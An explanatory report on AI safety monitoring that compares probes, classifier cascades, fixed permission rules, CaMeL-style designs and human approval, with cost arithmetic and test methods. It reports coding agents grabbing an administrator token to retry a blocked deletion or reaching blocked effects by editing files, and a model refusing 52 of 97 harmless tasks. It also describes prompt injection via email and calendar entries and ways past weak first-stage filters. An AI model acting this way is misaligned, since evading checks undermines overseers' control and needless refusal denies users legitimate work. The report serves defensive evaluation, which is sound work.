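The cheapest first stage is usually a probe. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has computed about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*).

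Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and *σ* a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit *w* and *b* to examples labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the main model.

Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

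The probe scores each token, and the developer has to combine these scores into one verdict. Simple averaging works badly on long texts. If ten tokens in a text of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, the average is about 0.02. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used the highest value of a moving average, in which each new value is the mean of the current token's score and the previous value. In this example, the highest value would be about 0.9 if the ten high-scoring tokens were next to each other. The later Anthropic probe averages over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token can't make the probe flag a harmless answer.

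Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers on requests about biological weapons. They trained each judge on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested it on roughly 6,500 harmful ones, including some written by paid attackers. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A probe that averaged over the text did worse than a classifier 0.6% of the main model's size. The researchers also retrained only a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, and it did about as well as a separate model a quarter of the main model's size. They say it uses around 4% of the main model's computation, but this figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models' architecture confidential.

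They then used these cheap judges as the first stage of a cascade, in front of a classifier as large as the main model. The best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, with no significant loss in performance. At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier, although its first stage was a much weaker judge.

The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different errors. A cascade of this kind flags a request only if the first stage escalates it and the large judge then flags it. Suppose the judge alone catches 95% of threats and flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and the first stage escalates 99% of threats and 10% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 94% of threats and flags only 0.05% of harmless requests. The operator can then lower the judge's threshold and catch more threats than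 the judge did alone, with fewer false alarms. But if the first stage also escalates every harmless request that the judge would flag, false alarms stay at 0.5%, and adding the first stage can only reduce the number of threats caught.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found more evidence that probes and separate classifiers make different errors, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests with human attackers. The scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. This is consistent with Yang's finding that adding a different kind of layer helps more than adding a second similar model. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers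 did, which matters for a product that many scientists use.

More elaborate probes save less time. The simplest probe that Meyoyan and Del Corro timed added about 3 ms and had an F1 score of 73.5% on a collection of chatbot prompts. The most elaborate one had 35 million trainable parameters, added 14 ms and scored 84.5%. When trained on a different collection, that probe scored 72.9% on the same chatbot prompts, still slightly above WildGuard's 70.8%. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that a probe may fail silently on kinds of harm that were absent from its training, and that a dedicated guard model may remain necessary where threats change quickly.

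A probe also requires access to the main model's activations. A company that uses its main model through a provider's API normally can't see them, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or use a separate judge. A company that runs its own model has to retrain the probe whenever it changes the model, because the probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

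Anthropic's classifiers show how much computation cascades and probes can save together. The 2025 system from Sharma and colleagues, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers, increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In their follow-up, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt this arrangement as a baseline and tested three successive replacements.

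Paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious vulnerability when one method produced answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation, relative to the baseline | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of ordinary queries refused |
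|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with two classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. It used 50% more compute than the baseline because a larger model had to read every answer.

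The cascade cut that cost by a factor of 5.4, partly because its second stage used a newer classifier that was already three times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the cost formula gives with the rounded figures above.

In the production system, a probe replaced the first stage and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 instead of 0.433, an eightfold saving that matches the reported figure. The probe also contributes to the final score for escalated cases, with a weight of 55%, and the larger classifier contributes the other 45%.

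The production system adds less than 1% to the main model's computation if the baseline added about 24%, as the 2025 system did. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1%.

The rebuilt baseline refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the improvement Anthropic reports, from 0.38 points in 2025 to 0.05% for the production system, came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The production system refused about 140 more queries per million than the cascade did. If all of those were false alarms at $2 each, they would cost $280 per million queries, which the operator would have to subtract from the savings in computation. The rates come from different periods and different main models, so the increase may have another cause. The researchers tested the production system in a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, running it on live traffic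 and recording its verdicts without acting on them.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost because the attackers found few vulnerabilities. If the baseline and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result that favourable less than 5% of the time. However, that calculation assumes queries are independent, and attackers build on their earlier attempts. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers more help, which may have made those systems look weaker than they are.

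The cascade had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities as the exchange classifier, but the counts were only five and two respectively, so the cascade could easily be twice as vulnerable. Experts outside the paid programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find methods that worked against the cascade across the questions. In about 1,700 hours of paid attacks on the production system, nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Anthropic designed the classifiers, ran the attack programme and graded the results, so an independent test of the production system would be valuable.

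### Escalating only the uncertain cases

In Anthropic's cascades, the first stage can clear a request but can't block one by itself. Another design lets the first stage block, allow or escalate, so the larger judge sees only the cases where the smaller one has low confidence. This saves more compute, but it depends on the smaller judge's confidence being low when its verdict is likely to be wrong.

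A well-calibrated judge is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) tested 18 guard models from four families on 10 benchmarks and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6% to 28%. Rescaling the scores reduced the gap to below 2.5% in most cases. With rescaled scores, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter judge to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger judge's accuracy and cost 55% less. If cost is proportional to size, the smaller judge costs a quarter as much as the larger one, so the cascade must have escalated about 20% of cases.

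Losing a percentage point of accuracy can still matter a lot. If the loss were all false alarms, a service with almost no threats in its traffic would see about 10,000 more of them per million requests, whereas the judge in the invented example raised 500 in total. An operator therefore needs to know whether the loss consists of misses or false alarms, and how large it is on the operator's own traffic.

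Majhi and colleagues built a cascade of this type, GuardChain, from much simpler parts. It first checks the prompt against a set of text patterns. A word-based classifier that runs on an ordinary processor then blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and escalates the rest to Mamba, a language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a GPU. The table compares GuardChain with its two classifiers and with an even simpler word-based classifier, a support vector machine (SVM). The unfamiliar prompts comprise 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from sources absent from training. The counts in the last column for the three single classifiers are calculated from their published precision and catch rates.

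| System | F1 on familiar prompts | Time on familiar prompts | Cost per million requests | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Unfamiliar harmless prompts flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM alone | 0.964 | 3 ms | $0.17 | 27% | 7 |
| GuardChain's word-based classifier alone | 0.968 | 49 ms | $2.77 | 26% | 3 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 24 ms | $6.80 | 97.5% | about 42 |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 33 ms | $3.58 (unfamiliar prompts) | 40% | 7 |

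On familiar prompts, GuardChain settled 80% of cases with the word-based classifier and sent only 1.9% to the GPU, but the SVM alone was more accurate and about ten times faster. The text patterns probably lowered GuardChain's accuracy, because they settled 18% of the prompts before a better classifier could process them. GuardChain was also slower than Mamba alone, because the word-based classifier took twice as long as Mamba, the model whose use it was meant to reduce. An operator should therefore compare a cascade with each of its parts before adopting it.

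The cascade was more useful on unfamiliar prompts. Adding the GPU stage raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, at about half the cost of running Mamba on everything. Mamba alone scored 0.981, but 97% of these prompts were attacks, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. Mamba also flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, so part of its high catch rate comes from flagging prompts too readily. The test can't show whether an operator with mostly harmless traffic should prefer Mamba alone to the cascade.

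### Threats that never reach the second stage

If the first stage clears a threat, the second stage never sees it. The cascade's catch rate is

*d₁* × *d₂*,

where *d₁* is the share of threats that the first stage escalates and *d₂* is the share of those that the second stage catches. With a *d₁* of 90%, even a perfect second stage would leave the cascade missing 10% of threats.

GuardChain's GPU stage caught 397 of the 2,307 unfamiliar attacks that the earlier stages had missed. The remaining 1,910, or 60% of all the unfamiliar attacks, got through the whole pipeline, compared with the 72% that Majhi and colleagues report. Escalating a wider range of scores helps somewhat. Widening the range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 on the unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573 and added only about 4 ms to the average time.

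A cascade can also lose money if its first stage escalates too few threats. In the invented example, the cascade costs $2,200 per million requests and would prevent $5,000 in losses if the first stage escalated every threat that the judge could stop. It therefore breaks even when the first stage escalates 44% of them. On unfamiliar attacks, GuardChain kept only about 41% of the catches that Mamba made alone, which would be too few for the cascade in the example to break even.

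Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get a harmful request past the weak first stage never has to face the stronger one. They did not test their own cascades against attacks designed to defeat them, so their favourable results don't address this risk. For the later cascade, Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests, so it sent as much as 10% of traffic to the second stage when far less than 1% needed blocking.

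Sending a random sample of cleared requests to the second stage works well for finding missed cases of common problems such as spam, but not for finding rare threats. If ten million requests contain 100 threats and the first stage clears ten of them, a 1% sample of the cleared requests would contain 0.1 threats on average. For rare threats, the operator has to run known attacks through the first stage alone, including attacks written to get past it, and measure the share it escalates.

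## Other controls that can replace a judge, and reasons to keep one anyway

A judge that stops 80% of fraudulent refunds is valuable if an agent can pay anyone any amount, but nearly worthless if the payment system already blocks payments to strangers. Using a cascade or a probe to make the judge cheaper to run doesn't change this. Some alternatives to a judge are deterministic controls, which are fixed rules or permissions that block an action without any model's judgement. Others rely on the judgement of the main model or a person.

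### Taking away a tool or a permission

If an agent can't send messages, nobody can trick it into emailing customer records to a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to prompt injection. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal the contents of an inbox through a spam email, so a designer can prevent the theft by letting the agent read only email from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or letting it send email only to trusted recipients.

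The operator loses any task that needs the missing capability. An assistant that reads email only from trusted senders can't summarise the rest of the inbox. Meta accepts that some tasks need all three properties and requires human approval or another reliable check for them. A judge could serve as that check. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. A coding agent that reads only trusted files can satisfy the rule and still delete the wrong branches.

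Broad permissions also leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, an injected instruction can still get the system to leak data in a plausible message.

### Fixed rules on actions

Restricting individual actions with rules leaves an agent more useful than removing the whole tool. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John can use, with a limit of $500. AWS applies such rules outside the agent's code, so they hold however the developer built the agent.

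The wording of an email cannot change such a rule's result, but the rule may not do what its author intended. The description of the AWS example allows refunds of "$500 or less", while the code permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete handwritten policies. Progent can also use a language model to write and update the rules. That saves work, but malicious text in a tool's output could then lead the model to relax the rules.

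A fixed rule also holds against a persistent agent. In a small experiment on coding agents, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent tried a blocked deletion with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The rule-based gate refused it seven times. Such attempts were rare. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, and agents without a gate or any special rules took a prohibited action in 4 of 60 runs. The study draws no conclusion about whether the gate was better than written instructions.

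### A refund agent, with a judge and with two rules

Suppose a shop's agent reads customer email and issues refunds. In this invented example, it proposes 10,000 legitimate refunds a month and 40 that it shouldn't pay:

- Ten would go to an attacker's account because of an instruction hidden in an email, at $800 each.
- Five are the agent's own errors and would overpay customers by $1,000 each.
- Twenty-five would go to customers who falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, at $60 each.

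The shop first puts a judge on every refund. The judge reads the email, the order and the proposed payment. It stops eight of the redirected refunds, four of the errors and five of the false claims. It also flags 0.5% of legitimate refunds, and each false flag costs $5 of staff time. Running the judge costs a tenth of a cent per refund.

The shop then tries two rules instead. The agent can pay only the card used for the order, and any refund above $200 goes to staff. The list of approved cards comes from the payment records, and the agent can't edit it. Under these rules, 400 legitimate refunds go to staff because the amount exceeds the limit or the customer has closed the card. The figures assume that staff make no mistakes on these cases, which favours the rules.

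| Arrangement | Losses | Staff time on legitimate refunds | Running the judge | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $14,500 | $0 | $0 | $14,500 |
| Judge on each refund | $3,800 | $250 | $10 | $4,060 |
| Fixed limit and approved recipients | $1,500 | $2,000 | $0 | $3,500 |
| Rules, then the judge | $1,200 | $2,240 | $10 | $3,450 |

The judge saves $10,440 a month compared with no control, but only $50 a month once the rules are in place. If it caught four false claims instead of five, adding it to the rules would lose $10 a month.

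The rules are cheaper than the judge only while they send fewer than 512 legitimate refunds to staff. A furniture shop, where most refunds exceed $200, would need a higher limit or might do better with the judge. An attacker who adapts would shift the comparison toward the rules. If the judge caught only four of the ten redirected refunds, losses under the judge would rise by $3,200, while the recipient rule would still stop all ten.

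The limit also needs to cover the total paid on each order, since otherwise the agent could pay the same customer $199 ten times. Neither rule checks whether a parcel arrived, so detecting false claims still requires judgement.

### Keeping untrusted text away from control of the agent

The refund rules limit what a hijacked agent can do. Another approach is to build the agent so that the email can't control the agent's actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs, which all restrict the agent once it has read untrusted text so that the text can't trigger a consequential action.

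| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model pick the wrong listed action, if the text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
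| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the models without tools | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
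| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the removal |

The best-known version of "code then execute" is CaMeL, from 2025. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before each tool call. If the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry could change the text of the email, but it couldn't make the agent send another one.

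*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with similar task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One reason is that the privileged model must write its program before seeing any tool output. CaMeL can also be expensive to run. In *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival defence, CaMeL used the most tokens of all the defences compared on GPT-4o-mini.

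The protection reduced average attack success in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining attack worked because one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that passes such text through a separate channel, and no attack succeeded against it. That version lowered task success on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

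These designs leave the content of an action to judgement. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the fixed plan then sends that reply. Labels that track private data can block this, but they don't help if the plan itself branches on a private value, because the choice of branch reveals it. In the refund shop, a fixed plan would stop an email from adding a payment, but a customer could still lie about the parcel.

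### Better refusals in the main model

Individual models differed widely from the 12.9% average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. None of the 949 attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded, so neither CaMeL nor a judge could have improved its result. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed.

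Better training requires no extra call and works against many threats at once, including harmful questions that no permission could block. But an operator that rents its main model can't improve the refusals itself and may have to pay for a better model. A model can also refuse too often. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. And since refusals depend on the main model's own judgement, the operator has no second check when that judgement is wrong.

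### Human approval, and the classifier that replaced much of it

A human reviewer can stop any action they recognise as dangerous, but the agent has to wait for them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even vigilant ones could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's engineering account, or 97% according to its August article. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But paid testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the prompts.

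Auto mode moves most of these decisions to software. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. The edits can skip it because version control lets the user review them later. The user's own permission rules still apply, except those broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The classifier checks everything else. On real actions, it had a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, while its fast first stage alone missed 1.8%.

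In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Changing the classifier's instructions didn't fix this without unacceptable drawbacks. A fixed rule could block every such overwrite, but it would also block the ones users want.

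Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on what the user did before. For someone who skipped all permission prompts, it is a large improvement. For someone who would have refused more than 83% of the same actions, it is a step backwards. Let *s* be the share of dangerous commands that run in sessions without prompts, and *h* the share that people refuse when they do see a prompt. The baseline miss rate is then

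1 − (1 − *s*)*h*.

If *s* is 25% and *h* is 13.6%, the testers' average, the baseline is about 90%, compared with 11% for the classifier on the same planted commands. A team that never skips prompts and refuses 95% of dangerous commands has a baseline of 5% and would be less safe with the classifier alone. The 25% comes from real sessions and the 13.6% from a practice environment, so a team should measure both for itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

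Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people did in each mode.

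*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, was much less favourable. It used 128 tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of the work unclear, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Even among the 160 it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

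Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and 17% to their different workload. Their result shows that the unchecked edits can be as dangerous as the actions the classifier is meant to stop. It's unclear whether manual approval would have been safer, because their abstract gives no comparison with human reviewers on the same tasks. The test dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

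Willison wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He doubts that any version of the judge could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step in running the tests. He would rather deny agents access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Review after the fact

Auto mode relies on later review for edits inside the project. Later review adds no delay and suits actions that are easy to undo, but not ones that leak a password. A file edit that changes a live system may also do damage before anyone reviews it.

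Later review can also use information that a judge doesn't have when it sees only one action at a time. In the refund example, the judge stopped only five of 25 false claims. A monthly check might reveal that several claims came from the same address, and the shop could then refuse further refunds there. It probably wouldn't recover the money already paid, but at $60 a claim the shop can afford the loss. It would be better to block the $800 payments to attackers before they go out.

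### Reasons to keep a judge that shows little gain

If the rules stop everything the refund shop's judge would have caught next quarter, the judge will save nothing. The shop could still have good reasons to keep it, but each depends on something the shop can check.

One reason to keep a judge is that an operator can update it without retraining the main model. Anthropic did this after Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found attacks that got past auto mode's classifier. It responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. With a starting miss rate of 12%, that is a gain of about six percentage points and a loss of nearly two.

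This is good evidence that updates can work, though Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms rose. A team that keeps its judge for this reason should be able to show how quickly it has fixed past failures and how well the fixes worked on cases not used to develop them. It should also consider whether a new fixed rule would have been faster.

A judge also leaves a record of suspicious actions, but fixed rules can do that too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the gate's log recorded the seven refused deletion attempts, while the log of the service behind it showed nothing. A large number of flags doesn't prove that the record is useful, either. Anthropic cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that the classifier is useful, but we can't tell whether it is without knowing how many of the denials were correct.

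To test whether the judge's record of verdicts justifies keeping it, the shop could give two groups of reviewers the same logs and the same amount of time, but show the verdicts to only one group. If that group finds more incidents, the verdicts are useful. The shop could then run the judge in a shadow deployment, which would record its verdicts without blocking any customers.

The judge may also catch failures after the main model changes. Attack success can depend heavily on the model, as the range from 0% to 36.1% shows. In the Trajectory Labs tests, only 0.09% of injections succeeded against unguarded Claude models, but 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% in a mode that reviews its actions. A shop that measured no benefit from a judge on one model could therefore see a large benefit on another, including a cheaper model that it uses only when the main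 one is unavailable.

The shop can treat the judge as insurance against a faulty model. If the judge costs $250 a month and would prevent $10,000 in losses in a month with a faulty model, it pays for itself if more than one month in 40 is like that. The shop would have to show that the judge catches the failures of models it might switch to, and that testing before the switch would have missed them. Otherwise, testing before each change is cheaper than running a judge all year. The payment rules also keep working when the model changes.

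The last reason to keep a judge concerns independence more than catch rates. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that judgement must sit outside the system it governs. A company can't govern an AI system that it also builds and runs, just as a football team can't referee its own match, however fair its players are. Sawaf adds the practical argument that if a system evaluates itself, anything that corrupts its behaviour may also corrupt the evaluation.

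The practical argument supports a separate judge only if its failures are independent of the main model's. Yang found that judges from different companies often miss the same threats, so using a different supplier isn't enough evidence of independence. The shop would need to measure how often its judge and main model fail together. Sawaf accepts that an evaluator can be reliable when it is trivially independent, like a thermostat in a room. A payment limit enforced outside the agent is closer to that than a second language model is.

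The argument about authority is harder to answer with data, because Sawaf says that even a flawless internal evaluator would not count as governance. But a judge that the operator buys, configures and can switch off doesn't meet his conditions either. He requires a layer that is produced and hosted by someone other than the operator, answers to another body, and makes decisions that outsiders can inspect. He offers no empirical test of such a layer. An operator who keeps a judge on these grounds would have to show who else can read its verdicts and who can stop the operator from overruling them.

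## How to run the test on a deployed system

A company should choose the threat, the measure and the decision rule before it compares its system with and without a judge. If the team chooses them after seeing the results, it can easily pick versions that favour the outcome it hoped for.

### Name the threat and the loss

Suppose a web-hosting company has a support agent that can change the contact address on an account. The agent normally sends a code to the old address first, but customers who have lost access to that address can answer security questions instead. In this invented example, strangers get through the security questions and take over 40 websites a month, and each takeover costs the company $500. The company is considering a judge that reads the conversation before the agent changes the address.

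"Unauthorised change of a contact address" is a good threat to test because two reviewers will usually agree on whether it happened. "Harmful behaviour" is too vague. The company also writes down its decision rule and whether a case the judge escalates to staff counts as stopped.

### Fix the baseline and collect the cases

The baseline is the system without the judge, including the main model's version, its instructions, the permissions and any human review. If the company rewrites its security questions halfway through the test, it can't tell whether the judge or the new questions reduced takeovers. Any easy fix it already plans to make belongs in the baseline from the start.

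The company then needs threats that the baseline misses and a large sample of ordinary traffic. Victims of takeovers complain, so the company can pull the records of 60 past cases. Most other threats are harder to collect. In the earlier example, one threat per million requests got past the other layers, so collecting 50 missed threats would take 50 million requests, and someone would still have to recognise the threats.

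For rare threats, a team has to construct test cases. It can adapt incidents from other companies, use public collections, or pay specialists to write attempts. For each kind of harm, Waibl and colleagues aimed for 30 handwritten requests, 40 from existing collections and 30 from a language model, so that no single source dominated. Two of the researchers approved every request. To test whether a second classifier adds coverage, a team has to run such cases through its baseline and keep the ones the baseline fails to stop. It should run each case several times, because a model that answers a request once may refuse it the next time.

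Constructed cases can show what share of each kind of threat a judge catches, but not how common each kind is. They can also contain hints that real cases wouldn't. Yang gave a DeepSeek model 87 dangerous cloud actions, and it failed to block seven of them. When the prompt also included the human-written description of each action, the model blocked all 87.

The judge should receive cases in the test exactly as it would in production. Yang had three judges assess about 100 actions in batches of ten and then one at a time, and between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed.

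### Set the threshold on separate data

If the team chooses a threshold and tests it on the same cases, the threshold will look better than it is because it fits those cases' quirks. The team should split the cases first, choose the threshold on one part, and leave the other part untouched until the final comparison. All variations of one attack should go into the same part. The sample of harmless requests has to be large, because a judge that flags 0.05% of them will flag only about five in 10,000.

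A small study shows how tuning and scoring can become entangled. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, searched automatically for the best safeguards around Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The search covered four optional safety instructions and a classifier that could replace an answer with a refusal. The classifier was either off, blocking at a score of 0.5, or blocking at 0.8, which gives 48 combinations. Each faced 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. These are the results without any of the safety instructions:

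| Filter | Malware requests scored as harmful | Jailbreaks scored as harmful | Harmless prompts scored as harmful | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 98% | 42% | none |
| Blocks at 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% | about 0.1 s |
| Blocks at 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% | about 0.1 s |

Abdulkadir highlights the fall in the malware figure from 48% to 38% with the 0.8 cut-off. A filter that blocks at 0.8 stops fewer answers than one that blocks at 0.5, so its better result is probably luck. The model's answers varied between runs, and the gap between 44% at 0.5 and 38% at 0.8 is three prompts. Averaged over the reported combinations of safety instructions, the malware figure was 49.9% without the filter, 43.5% with the 0.5 cut-off and 47.5% with the 0.8 cut-off, as expected.

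The same classifier filtered the answers and scored the results, so, as Abdulkadir acknowledges, the filter and the score share blind spots. The score for harmless prompts can also improve when the filter wrongly blocks a harmless answer, so the fall from 42% to 22% may partly reflect false alarms. If the study scored answers with a cut-off of 0.5, any answer that passed the 0.5 filter should have counted as safe. The remaining 44% and 90% would then be the filter's own refusals, which the classifier marked as harmful because its input also includes the request.

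Abdulkadir used Optuna, a standard optimisation tool, to try 24 combinations of settings on ten prompts from each set, then tested the best five on all the prompts. This automatic search took about an eighth of the time needed to test all 48 combinations and found similarly good settings. An operator could use such a search to choose a threshold, but the best result out of 48 is partly due to luck, so the chosen setting needs a final test on new cases with a different scorer.

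### Run both systems on the same cases

Using the same cases for both systems prevents one from looking better because it had easier cases. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare paired results like these. It uses only the cases on which the systems differ. If the first system alone misses *x* threats and the second alone misses *y*, the test calculates

(*x* − *y*)² / (*x* + *y*).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. For small counts, it is better to calculate directly how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

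Yang used this test on two sets of verdicts, an older one recorded as coming from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a newer one from Sonnet 5. Of 560 dangerous actions, the older set missed 15 that the newer set caught, and the newer set missed 72 that the older set caught. The formula gives 57²/87, or about 37, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other 473 actions, on which the two sets agreed, don't affect the result.

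If a judge can only block, adding it can't create a new miss on the same answers, so *y* is zero. Six extra catches are then enough for a significant result, but this shows only that the judge catches something, and the company needs to know how much. McNemar's test is more informative for comparing two candidate judges, or for an agent that tries another approach after a block and may do something the baseline never did. Testing such an agent requires complete runs with and without the judge, preferably several of each.

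The company should compare the systems on harmless cases in the same way.

### Decide how many cases are enough

If a test finds no misses in *n* independent cases, the true miss rate may still be above zero, and a reasonable upper limit is about 3/*n*. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

In one of Yang's collections, the rule layer paired with any of the judges missed none of 129 dangerous actions. The true miss rate could still be about 2.3%. A system that missed 1% of such threats would catch all 129 about 27% of the time. A team would need to test about 3,000 threats without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. The cases also have to be independent, because 129 rewordings of one attack provide little more evidence than a single case.

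Added coverage depends on the number of baseline misses in the test. The table below assumes that the judge catches half of those misses. The break-even figures use the same invented service as before, where the judge cost $1,500 per million requests.

| Baseline misses tested | 95% interval for the judge's catch rate | Break-even loss per threat | Threats to collect if the baseline misses 10% | Threats to collect if it misses 1% |
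|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19–81% | $1,800–$8,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 36–64% | $2,300–$4,200 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 40–60% | $2,500–$3,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 45–55% | $2,700–$3,300 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Ten misses are enough to recognize a judge that is nearly useless or nearly perfect, but not to distinguish well between judges in the middle. Between 50 and 100 is a sensible target for most teams. Collecting 400 is rarely worthwhile if the team can only guess the loss to within a factor of ten.

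The last column shows how hard it is to test an addition to a good baseline. A team can save effort by writing cases aimed at the baseline's known weaknesses, but it can't then use those cases to estimate how often the baseline fails.

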